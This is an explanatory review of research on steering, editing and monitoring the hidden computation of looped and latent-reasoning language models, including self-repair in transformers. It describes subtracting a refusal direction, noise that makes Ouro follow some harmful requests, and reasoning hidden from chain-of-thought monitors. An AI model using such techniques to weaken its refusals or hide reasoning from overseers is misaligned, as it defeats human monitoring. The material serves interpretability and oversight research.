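# When to intervene in iterative latent computation: steering, editing and monitoring looped and latent-reasoning models

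## Looped models, latent reasoning and three kinds of intervention

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all such models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. The vector at a given position and depth is called the hidden state. A layer mostly adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

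In an ordinary transformer, each layer runs once per token. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times per token. A latent chain-of-thought model runs its layers once per position, but for a while it feeds its own hidden state back in as input in place of a written word. Both designs move part of the reasoning out of the text and into vectors. Anyone who wants to change or read that reasoning has to choose which round of the computation to do it in.

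### How a loop works

One formula covers the looped models:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here h(k) is the hidden state after k iterations, f is the repeated block, which has the same weights every time, and x is the prompt. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes how a shared output head can turn the state into a prediction after each iteration, so a run of four iterations gives four successive predictions of the same next token.

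Looped models differ in whether x enters at every iteration. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a carry loop if the prompt enters once and then remains only in the state, and a re-read loop if the model receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration.

```
Carry loop     prompt -> h(0) -> [block] -> h(1) -> [block] -> h(2) ... -> next token

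Re-read loop   noise  -> h(0) -> [block] -> h(1) -> [block] -> h(2) ... -> next token
                                    ^                  ^
                                 prompt             prompt
```

Ouro is the carry loop that most experiments use. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens and released it openly (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. The whole stack runs four times, so a token in the larger model passes through 192 layer applications. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but cut the number to four after training became unstable.

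Their training objective bears directly on where an outsider can read the model. Leaving out the averaging over text, it is

L = Σₜ p(t) · ℓ(t) − β · H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the next-token error the model would make if it answered after loop t, and p(t) is the probability that a small trained component, the exit gate, assigns to stopping there. The entropy term H(p) keeps the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop. Every loop end thus receives its own training signal and becomes a place where the output head works. The effect is quite local. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that the top token decoded at the ends of the first three loops agreed with the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. A single layer before the end of the last loop, agreement was only 71%.

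Huginn, the standard re-read loop, comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two of them, the prelude, run once and encode the prompt as e. Four form the core, which repeats. The last two, the coda, run once and lead to the output head. In symbols:

e = P(x), s(0) = random noise, s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), output = C(s(r))

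Each pass through the core R starts by merging e with the previous state. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations r at random during training, with a mean of 32, which unrolls to 132 layers. They computed the error only after the coda and propagated it back through only the last eight iterations. This procedure does not train intermediate states to be readable. They justify supplying the prompt again at each pass by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step and needs the data at each step to determine which way to move. The random start pushes the model towards an end state that does not depend on where it began.

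After a change to its state, Huginn therefore reads the prompt again at the next iteration, while Ouro's later loops have only the altered state to work from. Wang and Reid found that Ouro largely rebuilds its content in every loop, so edits won't necessarily last in Ouro and fade in Huginn. The two models also differ in that Ouro loops its entire stack and has training signals at the end of every loop, while Huginn loops only a small core and has no such signals. In the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, every re-read loop was trained with a random number of iterations, and every carry loop with either a fixed number or a learned stopping rule. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the training schedule as easily as from re-reading the prompt.

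### Hidden states fed back as latent steps

Ordinary reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, a method that replaces some or all of those written steps with latent ones. A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, in which its last hidden state becomes the next input vector and no word is chosen. Each hidden state fed back this way is one latent step. A second marker switches the model back to writing. Hao and colleagues generally fixed the number of latent steps in advance.

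Training proceeded in stages, starting with full written chains of thought. At stage k, latent steps replaced the first k written steps, and the model was scored only on the remaining text. This objective rewards a latent step for helping to predict what follows, but does not require it to encode the written step it replaced. The second latent step therefore may not hold the content of the second written step.

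*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) feeds states back in much the same way, with a small two-layer network between steps, and uses six latent steps. Its training differs in that the same network learns to solve problems both with written reasoning (as teacher) and with latent steps (as student). A penalty pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the one just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". With the small model GPT-2 as its base, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, against 44.1% for the same base fine-tuned on written reasoning. Here too, the training signal applies to the end of the process, so the individual steps can divide the work in any way.

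An iteration in a looped model updates the state at a position in place, whereas a latent step occupies its own position, which later steps can attend to. *Dynamics within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore models each step as a function of the question and all earlier steps. If step 3 is overwritten, steps 1 and 2 remain intact, and step 4 can still draw on them.

### Steering, editing, monitoring

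Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state to make some behaviour more or less likely:

h ← h + α·d

The steering vector d represents the behaviour, and the number α sets the strength. Refusal is a common example. Earlier work on models without a loop, which Olszowiec and colleagues cite, traced the refusal of harmful requests to a direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction should make a model more inclined to refuse, and subtracting it should make the model less inclined to. In a looped model, one must also specify whether to add d at one iteration only (a single-iteration intervention) or at that iteration and every later one (a sustained intervention).

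An edit replaces part of the state. Wang and Reid use the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The prompt never mentions Italy, but the concept appears in the hidden state before the model answers. A researcher could measure how strongly the state points in the Italy direction, remove that component and add an equal amount of the Japan direction. If the model then answers "yen", the Italy component helped determine the original answer.

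Ablation removes part of a model's internal state without replacing it. To remove a direction d of length one from a hidden state h, researchers apply h ← h − (h·d)d, which leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Li and colleagues instead set an entire latent step to zero. If an ablation changes the answer, the model depended on the removed part. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because later components can compensate for the loss. In activation patching, researchers record a hidden state in one run and copy it into another, for instance from the Italy riddle into the same riddle about a different country, to find out which states carry the information that differs between the runs.

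Monitoring reads the computation without changing it. A monitor is any system that reads states or outputs to flag a problem. It might use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states. For example, one could train a probe on the states that harmful and harmless requests produce after loop 1, and have it raise a flag before the model writes anything. A lens is more open-ended than a probe because it maps an intermediate state to a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's output head directly to the intermediate state. The coda lens, for Huginn, passes the state through the coda first. The Jacobian lens carries the state forward with a linear map, the average derivative of a later state with respect to the earlier one, and then applies the output head.

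Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used the logit and coda lenses on Huginn with sums such as 2*3+1. They tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the final result, 7, through the iterations, expecting 6 to rise first if the model was working step by step. Both rose together in the early iterations, with 7 ahead. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence against hidden step-by-step reasoning, because the reasoning could take a form that these lenses miss. A concept may also be legible in a state that the rest of the computation ignores, so Wang and Reid accept a lens reading only if an intervention along the same direction also changes what the model does.

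### Four meanings of "early"

The word "early" has at least four meanings in these models, and results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different ones.

| What "early" counts | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Coconut and CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | loops 1 to 4 | a random number in training (32 on average, sometimes far more), often 16 in experiments | does not apply |
| Layer within an iteration | 1 to 48 | 1 to 4 | the base model's layers, once per latent step |
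| Latent step | does not apply | does not apply | usually 1 to 6 |
| Written token | prompt, then answer | prompt, then answer | question, then (after the latent steps) answer |

Layer and iteration are easy to confuse in a looped model. Wang and Reid distinguish them by giving each firing of a layer its own number, called its depth. In Ouro-2.6B, counting from zero, depth is 48 times the loop number plus the layer number, so layer 10 fires at depths 10, 58, 106 and 154. The distinction matters because standard recording software attaches to a layer by name, and on a looped model it silently keeps only the last iteration's state. Steering code attached the same way would act in every loop, whether or not the user intended that.

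The layer can matter as much as the iteration. When Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last of Huginn's four core layers during arithmetic, they got words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state into digits. At the first core layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced general words about answering. A claim that a concept is unreadable at iteration 3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer and the lens.

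The timing of an intervention depends on the token as well as the loop. The prompt goes through all the loops before the model writes its first token, so a change at loop 4 on the prompt happens before a change at loop 1 on the third token of the answer. Olszowiec and colleagues analyse prompt tokens and answer tokens separately for a related reason. Iterations on the prompt show how well the model reads, while iterations on the answer show how soon it settles on what to write.

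### Stopping early and intervening early

Ouro can stop before its fourth loop. Its exit gate assigns a stopping probability at each loop, and the model answers once the running total passes a chosen threshold. Coconut and CODI can also answer after fewer latent steps than usual. Stopping early removes all later computation, whereas after an early intervention in a full run, the later computation still happens and can use the change, leave it unused or undo it.

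Li and colleagues did both on Coconut and CODI models. In one experiment they set a single latent step to zero, let the remaining steps run and counted how often the final answer changed. Several models changed their answers on 10 to 20% or more of the arithmetic problems, but mostly on fewer than 10% of commonsense questions. In the other experiment they stopped the run after step k and checked whether the correct answer was already available. On commonsense questions the share of solved problems rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, while on arithmetic it often kept rising up to the sixth step. This share is cumulative and cannot fall, because a problem counts as solved from the first step at which the truncated run gets it right, even if a later step would have made the answer wrong.

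Stopping early is closer to monitoring than to editing, because it only reads out the state the model has reached. Given the same text and starting state, the state after loop 2 is the same whether or not loops 3 and 4 follow. If the answer at loop 2 is correct, a monitor could have read it by then, but a different answer written in at loop 2 might not last through the remaining loops.

### Why timing matters for safety, and which models loop

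Developers can read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is reasoning towards something harmful. But the written reasoning does not always match the computation behind the answer, and this method misses any reasoning the model never writes down. To monitor or correct that unwritten reasoning, developers have to read and alter hidden states. When they do so matters a good deal, because a monitor has to detect harmful reasoning before the model acts, and a correction is useful only if its effect lasts until the output.

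Looped models have moved beyond research releases. On 20 November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. Three days later the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first looped model, which has 750 billion parameters. Willison (2026) quotes both companies' descriptions in *GLM-5.4*. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai converted GLM-5.4 from an ordinary trained model and that only layers 27 to 54 run twice. In Z.ai's test on a smaller model, the looped version scored higher than the unlooped version on all five benchmarks and wrote between 2% and about 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai takes this as a sign that some reasoning has moved from the text into the loop. Maier finds that plausible but points out that the looped version also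 had about 10% more training compute.

It is unsettled whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. Shortly before its release, The Information reported, from internal sources, that the model uses recurrent depth and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 relays his reply in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which introduces and translates an essay by Sebastian Raschka. A depth in that range limits how much serial reasoning the model can do per token without writing it out, but it is compatible with either a short loop or no loop. In the

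essay, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the architecture as a rumour. He also doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought, arguing that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out fewer intermediate steps.

Steering or editing a hidden state requires access to the model's weights, and as of 27 November Z.ai had not released GLM-5.4's weights. Outside researchers have instead worked on Ouro, Huginn and small Coconut and CODI models. Ouro runs four iterations and Huginn runs sixteen or more, while the new commercial looped models run two or three.

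## How a change at one iteration spreads or fades

If a researcher alters Ouro's hidden state after loop 2, the altered state passes through the whole stack twice more before the model outputs a token. In Huginn, a change made after iteration 8 of 16 passes through the core eight more times. Each pass can enlarge the change, shrink it or change its direction, and the best time to intervene depends on which of these happens.

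### The rule for small changes

Run the loop once normally and once with a small vector d(k) added to the state h(k). One iteration later, the gap between the two runs is approximately

d(k+1) = J(k) · d(k)

Here J(k) is the derivative of the block f with respect to the state, taken at h(k) while the prompt x stays the same. This derivative, the Jacobian, is a matrix. Each entry gives how far one coordinate of the next state moves when one coordinate of the current state moves. Over the rest of a run of K iterations, the matrices multiply:

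d(K) = J(K−1) ··· J(k+1) · J(k) · d(k)

An early change goes through more of these matrices than a late one. If they shrink it, little of it reaches the output, but if they enlarge it, it has a larger effect than a late change. The block's weights are the same at every iteration, but J(k) varies because it depends on the state.

Many loops approach a fixed point, a state h* that the block maps to itself, so that h* = f(h*, x). Near that point, J(k) is almost constant. Every small change eventually dies out if the spectral radius of J(k) (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below one, but changes in at least some directions grow if it is above one.

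However, a loop may stop before its long-run behavior appears. For example, a made-up Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns a push of (0, 1) into (2, 0.5) after one iteration and (1, 0.06) after four, about as large as the original push. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an eight-coordinate test loop that settles overall, but whose steps briefly grow again around the eighth iteration, possibly for this reason. The same loop settled at a gain more than twice the standard worst-case bound, so weight size alone is a poor guide to stability. In a model with four loops, temporary growth may matter more than the spectral radius.

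### Two illustrations

The next two examples illustrate the rule with invented equations and a state that is a single number. They are not models of Ouro or Huginn.

In the first example, h(k+1) = 0.5 h(k) + x. The derivative is 0.5 everywhere, so each iteration halves the effect of any earlier change to h. Over four iterations, adding 1 to h before the first iteration changes the final value by 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, while adding 1 before the last iteration changes it by 0.5. Adding 1 before all four changes it by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.9375. A late change therefore has a larger effect than an early one, and a repeated change has a larger effect than either. The loop approaches its only fixed point, 2x, from any starting value.

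The second loop is h(k+1) = tanh(2h(k)), starting from 0.05. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This loop has two stable resting points, and the state converges to about 0.96 if it is above zero and about −0.96 if it is below. The table shows the effect of a push of −0.2 at two different times.

| After iteration | No push | Pushed at the start | Pushed after iteration 4 |
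|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.92 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.96 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

The early push reverses the outcome, while the late one fades. Near zero the derivative is about 2, so a small change doubles at each iteration. Near 0.96 the derivative is about 0.17, so a small change shrinks to about 17% of its size at each iteration. A push of −0.2 is just enough to carry the state below zero after two iterations, but not after three. By the fourth iteration, the push would have to be larger than 0.63 in magnitude.

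### Which models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 iterations on 256 school arithmetic problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its final value. The distance shrank rapidly in Huginn, in a small re-read loop called Parcae and in a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a re-read loop. The state kept drifting in Ouro-1.4B.

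After a loop settles, its state still changes from layer to layer within each iteration. Blayney and colleagues show that every layer of the block approaches its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle in each iteration. Checking whether an intervention has faded therefore requires comparing states at the same layer. Geiping and colleagues had earlier seen the states of some tokens in Huginn circle or drift steadily instead of settling, but Blayney and colleagues found this in only 0.02% of tokens without a system prompt and 0.14% with a long one.

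Supplying the input again appears to be one cause of settling. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, most variants settled when the input was supplied again, and none did otherwise. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even when the input was supplied again, so the lack of this step may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

*Parcae* (2026), by Prairie, Novack and colleagues, writes the update of a re-read loop in a form that resembles the first toy example:

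h(k+1) = A · h(k) + B · e + (nonlinear part)

where e is the encoded prompt. In three converted models, Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 for A, close to the toy value of 0.5. The match is only suggestive, since the nonlinear part contains all the attention and feed-forward computation. The form also does not fit Ouro or Huginn, which normalise the state. But when Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models with A replaced by a single number, that number made a clear difference. At 0.25 the model stayed steady beyond its training depth. At 1.0 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

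A carry loop cannot simply shrink every change, because the prompt's influence would fade too. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if the spectral radius at the fixed point is below one, the influence of the starting state, which carries the prompt, falls exponentially with the number of iterations. Such a loop could still preserve a coarse choice, as the tanh example preserves the sign of its starting value.

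Ouro normally runs four loops, though, so its behaviour at 128 is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six loops and counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. In Ouro-2.6B, 93 to 96% of tokens settled, compared with only 10 to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, the size that Blayney and colleagues tested. In the three re-read models, 98 to 100% settled. Whether Ouro settles therefore depends on its size as well as on how many loops it runs.

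### Shrinking steps and shrinking disturbances

In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured each update as a fraction of the state's size. In Huginn this fraction fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 iterations. In Sona, their own 543-million-parameter recurrent model with a fixed depth of eight, it rose from 0.26 to 0.41. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) found that steps in a GPT-2-sized model shrank within five to ten iterations. Successive steps also differed in direction by roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so the state spiralled inwards instead of moving straight towards its resting point.

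Small steps are only indirect evidence that a push would fade. Near a fixed point, successive steps follow the same rule as a push, but they show only how J acts on the direction the state was already moving in. A push in another direction could behave differently.

Dau and colleagues tested this more directly by adding noise, a tenth as large as the state, at an intermediate iteration. In Huginn the noise shrank by a factor of 0.892 per iteration, halving about every six iterations. In Sona it grew by a factor of 1.067 per iteration, and in two ordinary transformers it grew by factors of 1.011 and 1.060 per layer. Huginn therefore behaves like the first toy example, except that the noise fades much more slowly.

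It is not clear why Huginn shrinks disturbances. Its random training depths may be one cause, but when Dau and colleagues trained Sona for another 1,000 steps with random depths, the growth factor was still 1.053, against 1.069 after the same amount of extra training at fixed depth. Sona had already trained for 40,000 steps, so longer training with random depths might do more. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, point instead to propagating the training error back through only the last few iterations. They trained models at a fixed depth of five iterations and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 25% when the training error was propagated through all five iterations, but by at most 2% when it was propagated through only the last two. Huginn's training also cuts off the error in this way, which may contribute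 to its stability, as may re-reading the prompt.

### Tokens settle at different times

An average over tokens hides a lot of variation. Huang and colleagues called a token in Huginn settled once the change in its state fell below 2% per iteration and stayed there. Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position in the text and the iteration at which it settled was only 0.14.

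Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, tracked the predictions of a small re-read model trained with an average of eight loops. The median token had settled by loop 6, but 33% of tokens were still changing at loop 7, about 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Spaces and line breaks settled first and content words last. These measurements come from one model and one training run, but they show a problem with any fixed schedule, since an intervention at loop 6 can reach a space after it has settled and a noun while it is still changing. A change to a settled token can still affect later tokens through attention.

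### Noise before the first iteration

Olszowiec and colleagues tested much larger disturbances on five carry loops and three re-read loops. They added random noise to the loop's starting state, only at the prompt's last position. An amplitude of 4 means noise four times as large as the state. For each prompt, they generated one clean answer and three noisy answers at every amplitude. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol assessed the results.

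The Ouro models still gave intact answers with noise up to the size of the state, and LoopUS, another carry loop, did so with noise up to half that size. At amplitude 2, the carry loops still wrote fluently but no longer refused reliably. Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. Of 73 answers that stopped being refusals, most reflected confusion: 24 answered a harmless misreading of the request, and 25 opened a reasoning trace that never reached an answer. Another 12 followed the harmful request. At amplitude 4, every carry loop produced either broken text or fluent text about something else.

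The re-read loops kept their usual rates of broken, fluent and refusing answers even at amplitude 50. Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7%. The number of iterations does not explain the difference in robustness. LoopUS ran 20 iterations and was as fragile as Ouro, while Parcae ran eight and was as robust as Huginn.

The test design partly explains this contrast. Re-read loops already start from random noise, and their encoded prompt stayed intact, whereas in the carry loops the noise damaged the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues call the collapse "prompt amnesia" and argue that noise erases the prompt from the only place where the model stores it. That explanation seems incomplete, because the noise hit only one position and attention could still access the states of the earlier prompt tokens.

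The experiment also added noise only at the start, so it doesn't show whether the same noise would do more or less damage at loop 3. A model that tolerates random noise may still be sensitive to a change in a chosen direction, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the direction for any particular concept.

### Loops with more than one resting point

The re-read language models reach similar answers from very different starting states, which fits the first toy example. Some small looped networks for puzzles are closer to the second example. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines one of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On one problem, its state had two resting points, one correct and one wrong, with a clear boundary between them. Runs that started nearer the correct point reached it in one or two steps. In the normal run,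 the state stayed near the wrong point for several rounds before jumping to the correct one, so a state that appears settled may still change.

The boundaries between regions of starting states that lead to different outcomes can be fractal. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) found such boundaries by holding the model, the problem and the loop schedule fixed and varying only the starting state, over grids of 200 by 200 points. Near such a boundary, a very small early push can change the outcome, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

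*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports an experiment on 239 states in which a recursive Sudoku model had almost settled on a wrong answer. The states were randomly perturbed, sometimes by as much as their own size, and then updated 64 more times. Every run still ended with the same wrong answer, but the larger the perturbation, the less often the state returned to where it had been. A state can evidently move a long way without changing the answer, so its distance from the original is a poor measure of whether an intervention worked.

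Another 4,073 failed runs had never settled, and in those runs the largest pushes produced a valid answer only 0.13% of the time. So a state that is still moving is not necessarily easy to correct. All these pushes were random, and a push aimed at the right solution might have done better.

### Changing the prompt that Huginn re-reads

In a re-read loop, one can change the encoded prompt e instead of the state. Wang and Reid did this to Huginn in two experiments, both with sixteen iterations.

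In the first, they weakened e by a constant factor from some iteration onwards. With e at three quarters of its normal strength, the model still produced its original next token for at least seven of eight prompts. With e at a quarter or less, it did so for none, even when they weakened e only in the last four iterations. When they removed e entirely from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank in the vocabulary went from 11 just before the cut to 2,749 at that iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level.

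The collapse suggests that the state cannot hold the answer without fresh input, but Huginn was never trained with a missing or very weak prompt, so the block may simply have failed on an unfamiliar input. The second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and Reid took three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and replaced one encoded prompt with the other partway through a run. Across 30 configurations, covering both directions of each swap and several starting iterations, the output always changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the swap began at iteration 12 with only four iterations left. The old answer faded within about two iterations of the swap, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four.

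That is much faster than random noise fades in Huginn. At the rate Dau and colleagues measured, about 80% of a disturbance would remain after two iterations. One reason is that the new prompt overwrites the old content. Another is that the same push moves the state in different directions on different prompts, so individual Jacobians can stay large while their average shrinks. When Wang and Reid averaged Jacobians over 1,000 text passages, the influence of a mid-run state on later states fell below 0.06 within four or five iterations, although random noise would keep more than half its size over that span. A fixed steering direction may therefore lose its predictable effect well before the disturbance itself fades.

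The average influence of the prelude, which produces e, did not fall with distance. The first toy example shows why a supplied input can have a lasting influence. Changing the state moves the loop's current position but leaves its resting point at 2x. Changing x moves the resting point itself, and the state covers 93.75% of the distance to the new one in four iterations. In a loop that re-reads its input, changing that input can therefore have a stronger effect than changing the state. A single change to e also acts as a sustained intervention, because the model reads e again at every remaining iteration.

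Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, provide separate evidence from small models trained from scratch. They chose a reference state for each input, set the loop's state to exactly that reference, and measured how far the next iteration moved it. In models that add the input again at each step, the state moved away from the reference, and in a case study the displacement tracked the strength of the input signal. The size of this effect can vary with the state. Huang and colleagues point out that in Huginn and Parcae the state may already have a component along the input direction, and this component strengthens or cancels the new input depending on the component's sign.

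Wang and Reid's swap also replaced the entire encoded prompt, even though only one word differed. This amounts to asking a different question partway through the run. A narrower edit to e, such as changing one concept's direction, might not persist as well. Some looped models don't allow the input to be edited between iterations. Kim and colleagues propose a design that uses the input once, to set a fixed reference and a starting state, and leaves it out of the repeated update. In Ouro, too, an intervention after the first loop has to change the state itself.

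## Self-repair in ordinary transformers

The Jacobian measures how large a change is after each iteration, but not which parts of the model enlarged or cancelled it. Researchers have traced those parts in ordinary transformers, where any response to a change must come from a later layer. They found that removing an important component often hurts a model's performance much less than the component's apparent contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. Several mechanisms can produce self-repair, and they have different implications for when to intervene.

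### How researchers measure repair

The score that the output head gives a token is the token's logit. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit is very nearly a sum of contributions from all the components. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let all the later layers respond. Self-repair is the difference:

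self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, adds 2.0 logits to the correct token. Ablating it removes those 2.0 logits, but the token's logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5 logits, so later components restored 75% of what was removed. If the logit had risen, the repair would have overshot. If it had fallen by 3.0 because later components work worse without the head's output, self-repair would be −1.0. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this downstream breakage.

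A much-studied example is the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, three attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the correct name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

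### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of self-repair after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts (resample ablation). They then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the replacement.

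McGrath and colleagues saw two kinds of response to ablation. When they ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the top token than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This is the Hydra effect in the narrow sense. The second response came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, an effect they call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

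At middle layers the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The direct effect of the ablated attention layer predicted the compensation best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. But nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from weaker erasure rather than from another attention layer taking over, as in the Hydra effect.

Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes models to develop backup components. This model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so favor redundancy.

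### Repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. In several model families, they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

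The first is normalisation. Before the output head, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. An ablation usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has offset 58% of the loss without any response from a later layer. In real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. The change in S also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M,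 S fell on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation and on all of them when they replaced the head's output with zeros.

The second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that depends on the head subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the measured repair is 0.7x. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responsible neurons change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

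Neither mechanism recovers the information that the head supplied. Rescaling amplifies what is left, and anti-erasure ends a subtraction.

### Layers that refine a guess

The iterative inference hypothesis could explain why later components take over a lost task. It holds that the state entering each layer is an estimate of the final output, and that the layer reduces the error in that estimate. If a name mover fails to copy "Mary", the name is still in the prompt and still needed to complete it, so a later head with the same ability can copy it without any component having to detect the failure.

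The idea is older than large language models. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) tested it on a 50-layer image classifier. If all the blocks in a stage of the network estimate the same representation, their average error should be close to zero. Across 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) adds that this account would fully apply only if the layers shared weights, as a looped model's do across iterations.

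Under the circuit hypothesis, a rival to iterative inference, each component has a specialised role on a particular pathway. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats the two as compatible and counts self-repair as support for iterative inference. Rushing and Nanda offer more direct evidence. When they added a head's output to its own input, some heads contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, which would make sense if their output also marks a task as finished. They also gave the backup name movers the state that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names.

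Some evidence counts against the hypothesis. According to Rushing and Nanda, heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to benefit from self-repair. Some tasks also depend on chains of specialised heads that have no duplicates at other depths. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and it probably describes some components much better than others.

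If it does hold for a given task, the outcome depends on the kind of intervention. An ablation leaves the evidence for the original answer in the prompt, so later layers can recover that answer. An edit that also changes the evidence gives those layers a different answer to refine, and they may strengthen it.

### Repair as standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in much apparent compensation, the components that seem to help after an ablation were already pushing against the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. Anti-erasure is an instance of this, and they propose that the same explanation covers self-repair in general.

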